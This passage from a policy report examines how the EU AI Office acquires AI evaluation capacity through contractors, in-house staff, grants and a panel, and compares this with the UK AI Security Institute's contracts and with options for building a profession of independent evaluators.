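Nine of the paper's 22 authors worked at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The others included researchers from RAND and from SaferAI, one of the contractors on CBRN risks. The 22 wrote in a personal capacity, and the JRC's *New paper in Science* (2026) states that their paper does not commit the AI Office. Even so, the paper is public evidence that the office's staff can do research and are willing to let other scientists criticise it.

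### Can the AI Office's own staff do more?

The office had practical testing skills before its contractors started. In July 2025, it and two other members of an international network of AI safety institutes ran cyber tests on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Four months earlier, Thurnherr and colleagues had found that the office had carried out no technical evaluations.

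The contracts could add to these skills, because contractors have to hold workshops with the office and brief its staff regularly. But they could also weaken them if contractors run all the difficult tests, because the office's engineers would learn to read reports but not to notice when a test has gone wrong. Having at least one of these engineers work on every major evaluation would reduce this risk.

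The office also has to keep the staff who learn from this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people, so losing a dozen would remove a third of it. People who leave may still be useful if they keep working in the field. Max Hasin, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, lists both the AI Office and METR as affiliations, so the office and its contractors already have some overlap.

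The panel's only visible contribution to the office's in-house expertise is Alessandro Abate, the lead scientific adviser. Other members can leave written advice, but staff will still need to know how to apply it.

### How does Britain buy evaluation work?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), also buys outside help. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) describes two contracts. The larger went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation. The smaller paid a company, Smarter Society, to run a fund that bought tests of dangerous capabilities from outside developers. DSIT wanted the fund to "massively increase" the institute's collection of tests.

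| | EU AI safety tender | British research partner | British evaluation fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | €9.08 million | £5 million | £2.3 million |
| Purpose | Risk models, tests and briefings for enforcement | Research and evaluations to inform decisions on AI security | More tests for the institute |
| Duration | Three years for at least two lots | From July 2025, no end date in the notice | October 2024 to March 2025 |
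| Publication | New tests are private to the Commission | No requirement in the notice | No requirement in the notice |

The two British contracts have different strengths. DSIT classified the larger one as research services, whereas the Commission used a code for evaluation consultancy. Rethink Priorities UK can study risks and safeguards as well as build tests, since the institute has no rules to enforce. The fund lasted just over five months. It could spend about £430,000 a month, more than the EU tender's average of about €250,000 a month across all six lots. This would help the institute collect tests quickly, but the EU's longer contracts are better for hiring and training people, since few groups would do that for five months of work.

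The British notices are no more open than the EU's. The institute is open mainly because it shares its own work. It has published a collection of benchmark tests alongside its free Inspect software, and an "Engineering Playbook" for evaluators (AISI, 2026). The AI Office could do the same without changing its contracts, at least for the work it owns.

### How would a research grant differ?

The EU also funds work on the same subject through Horizon Europe, its main research programme. Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a page from a network that advises applicants for EU research funding, describes a €7 million call for new ways to evaluate general-purpose models. Applicants propose their own research within broad themes, whereas the tender gives contractors a list of tasks. Grant holders should normally publish their results openly, and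 must make their benchmarks available to AI providers and policymakers. The call is limited to organisations in the EU and eight other countries, which include the United Kingdom but not the United States, so it is more likely to build expertise in Europe. It also aims to support the AI Office's evaluations, but the office can't simply order a test from a grant holder when a worrying model appears. Of 28 proposals, 20 passed the quality threshold. Those 20 asked for €75 million in total, far more than the €7 million available, and the Commission selected two.

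### Can small organisations win contracts?

A tender can help new evaluation groups grow only if they have a realistic chance of winning it. SamuelK, who explained the AI safety tender in a forum post, thought that organisations with fewer than 15 people would need a partner, those with 15 to 50 might be able to bid alone, and those with more than 50 people and over three years of history could bid alone. SamuelK also complained that the "same standard consultants" won many EU contracts on AI because they knew the paperwork, even when they understood little about the subject.

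SamuelK works for a company that sells help with bids, so exaggerating the difficulty of bidding could bring the company clients, although the post offered free advice. The results only partly support the complaint, because specialised non-profits won most of the known work on CBRN risks and loss of control.

Splitting the tender into six lots and allowing organisations to join as subcontractors probably helped smaller organisations. New groups in Europe are the most likely to lose out, because they need a substantial past project to win a contract and may need a contract to get their first substantial project. The short bidding period over the summer also favoured organisations that already had partners and a professional bid writer.

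Britain's larger contract attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and an SME won. DSIT used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of suppliers that have passed basic checks and can enter several competitions without proving their eligibility each time. The scoring also favoured expertise, with 70 percent of the marks for quality and 20 percent for price. This is encouraging for smaller bidders, but a medium-sized enterprise can have up to 249 employees, so the figures don't show how well a team of five would do.

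### What happens when the contracts end?

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a follow-up to the AI safety tender. The closest thing to one is its planned call for an EU evaluation capacity.

The panel's first term ends in mid-2028, and the contract on sociotechnical risks ends that December. The first tender took about nine months from its announcement to the start of work. If the next one takes as long, the Commission will have to announce it by the spring of 2028, or some contractors will have to move their staff to other projects. The Commission could also reappoint many of the panel's members, so that the panel and the contractors don't both change in the same year.

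In the Future of Life Institute's comments on the draft evaluation rules, Uuk proposed four ways to build a profession of independent evaluators: training programmes, dedicated funding for evaluation organisations, regular meetings to share methods, and a public register of evaluators who have worked with the AI Office. The workshops already do some of what the regular meetings would do.

Training would address the largest gap, since neither the contracts nor the panel provides for it. If a trainee cost €70,000 a year, ten two-year places would cost €1.4 million, slightly more than the budget for the manipulation lot. Trainees could work at universities and testing organisations in Europe and spend part of their time at the AI Office. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that the EU and Britain could jointly fund such training or exchange staff.

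Dedicated funding would let evaluation groups keep their teams between contracts and choose some of their own questions. It would be harder to secure, because the Commission already faces criticism over the resources it gives to enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

A register would cost very little. It would help providers and national authorities find experienced evaluators, and let outsiders see whether the office relies on the same few organisations. The Commission could add names after an evaluation ends if earlier publication would reveal an investigation.
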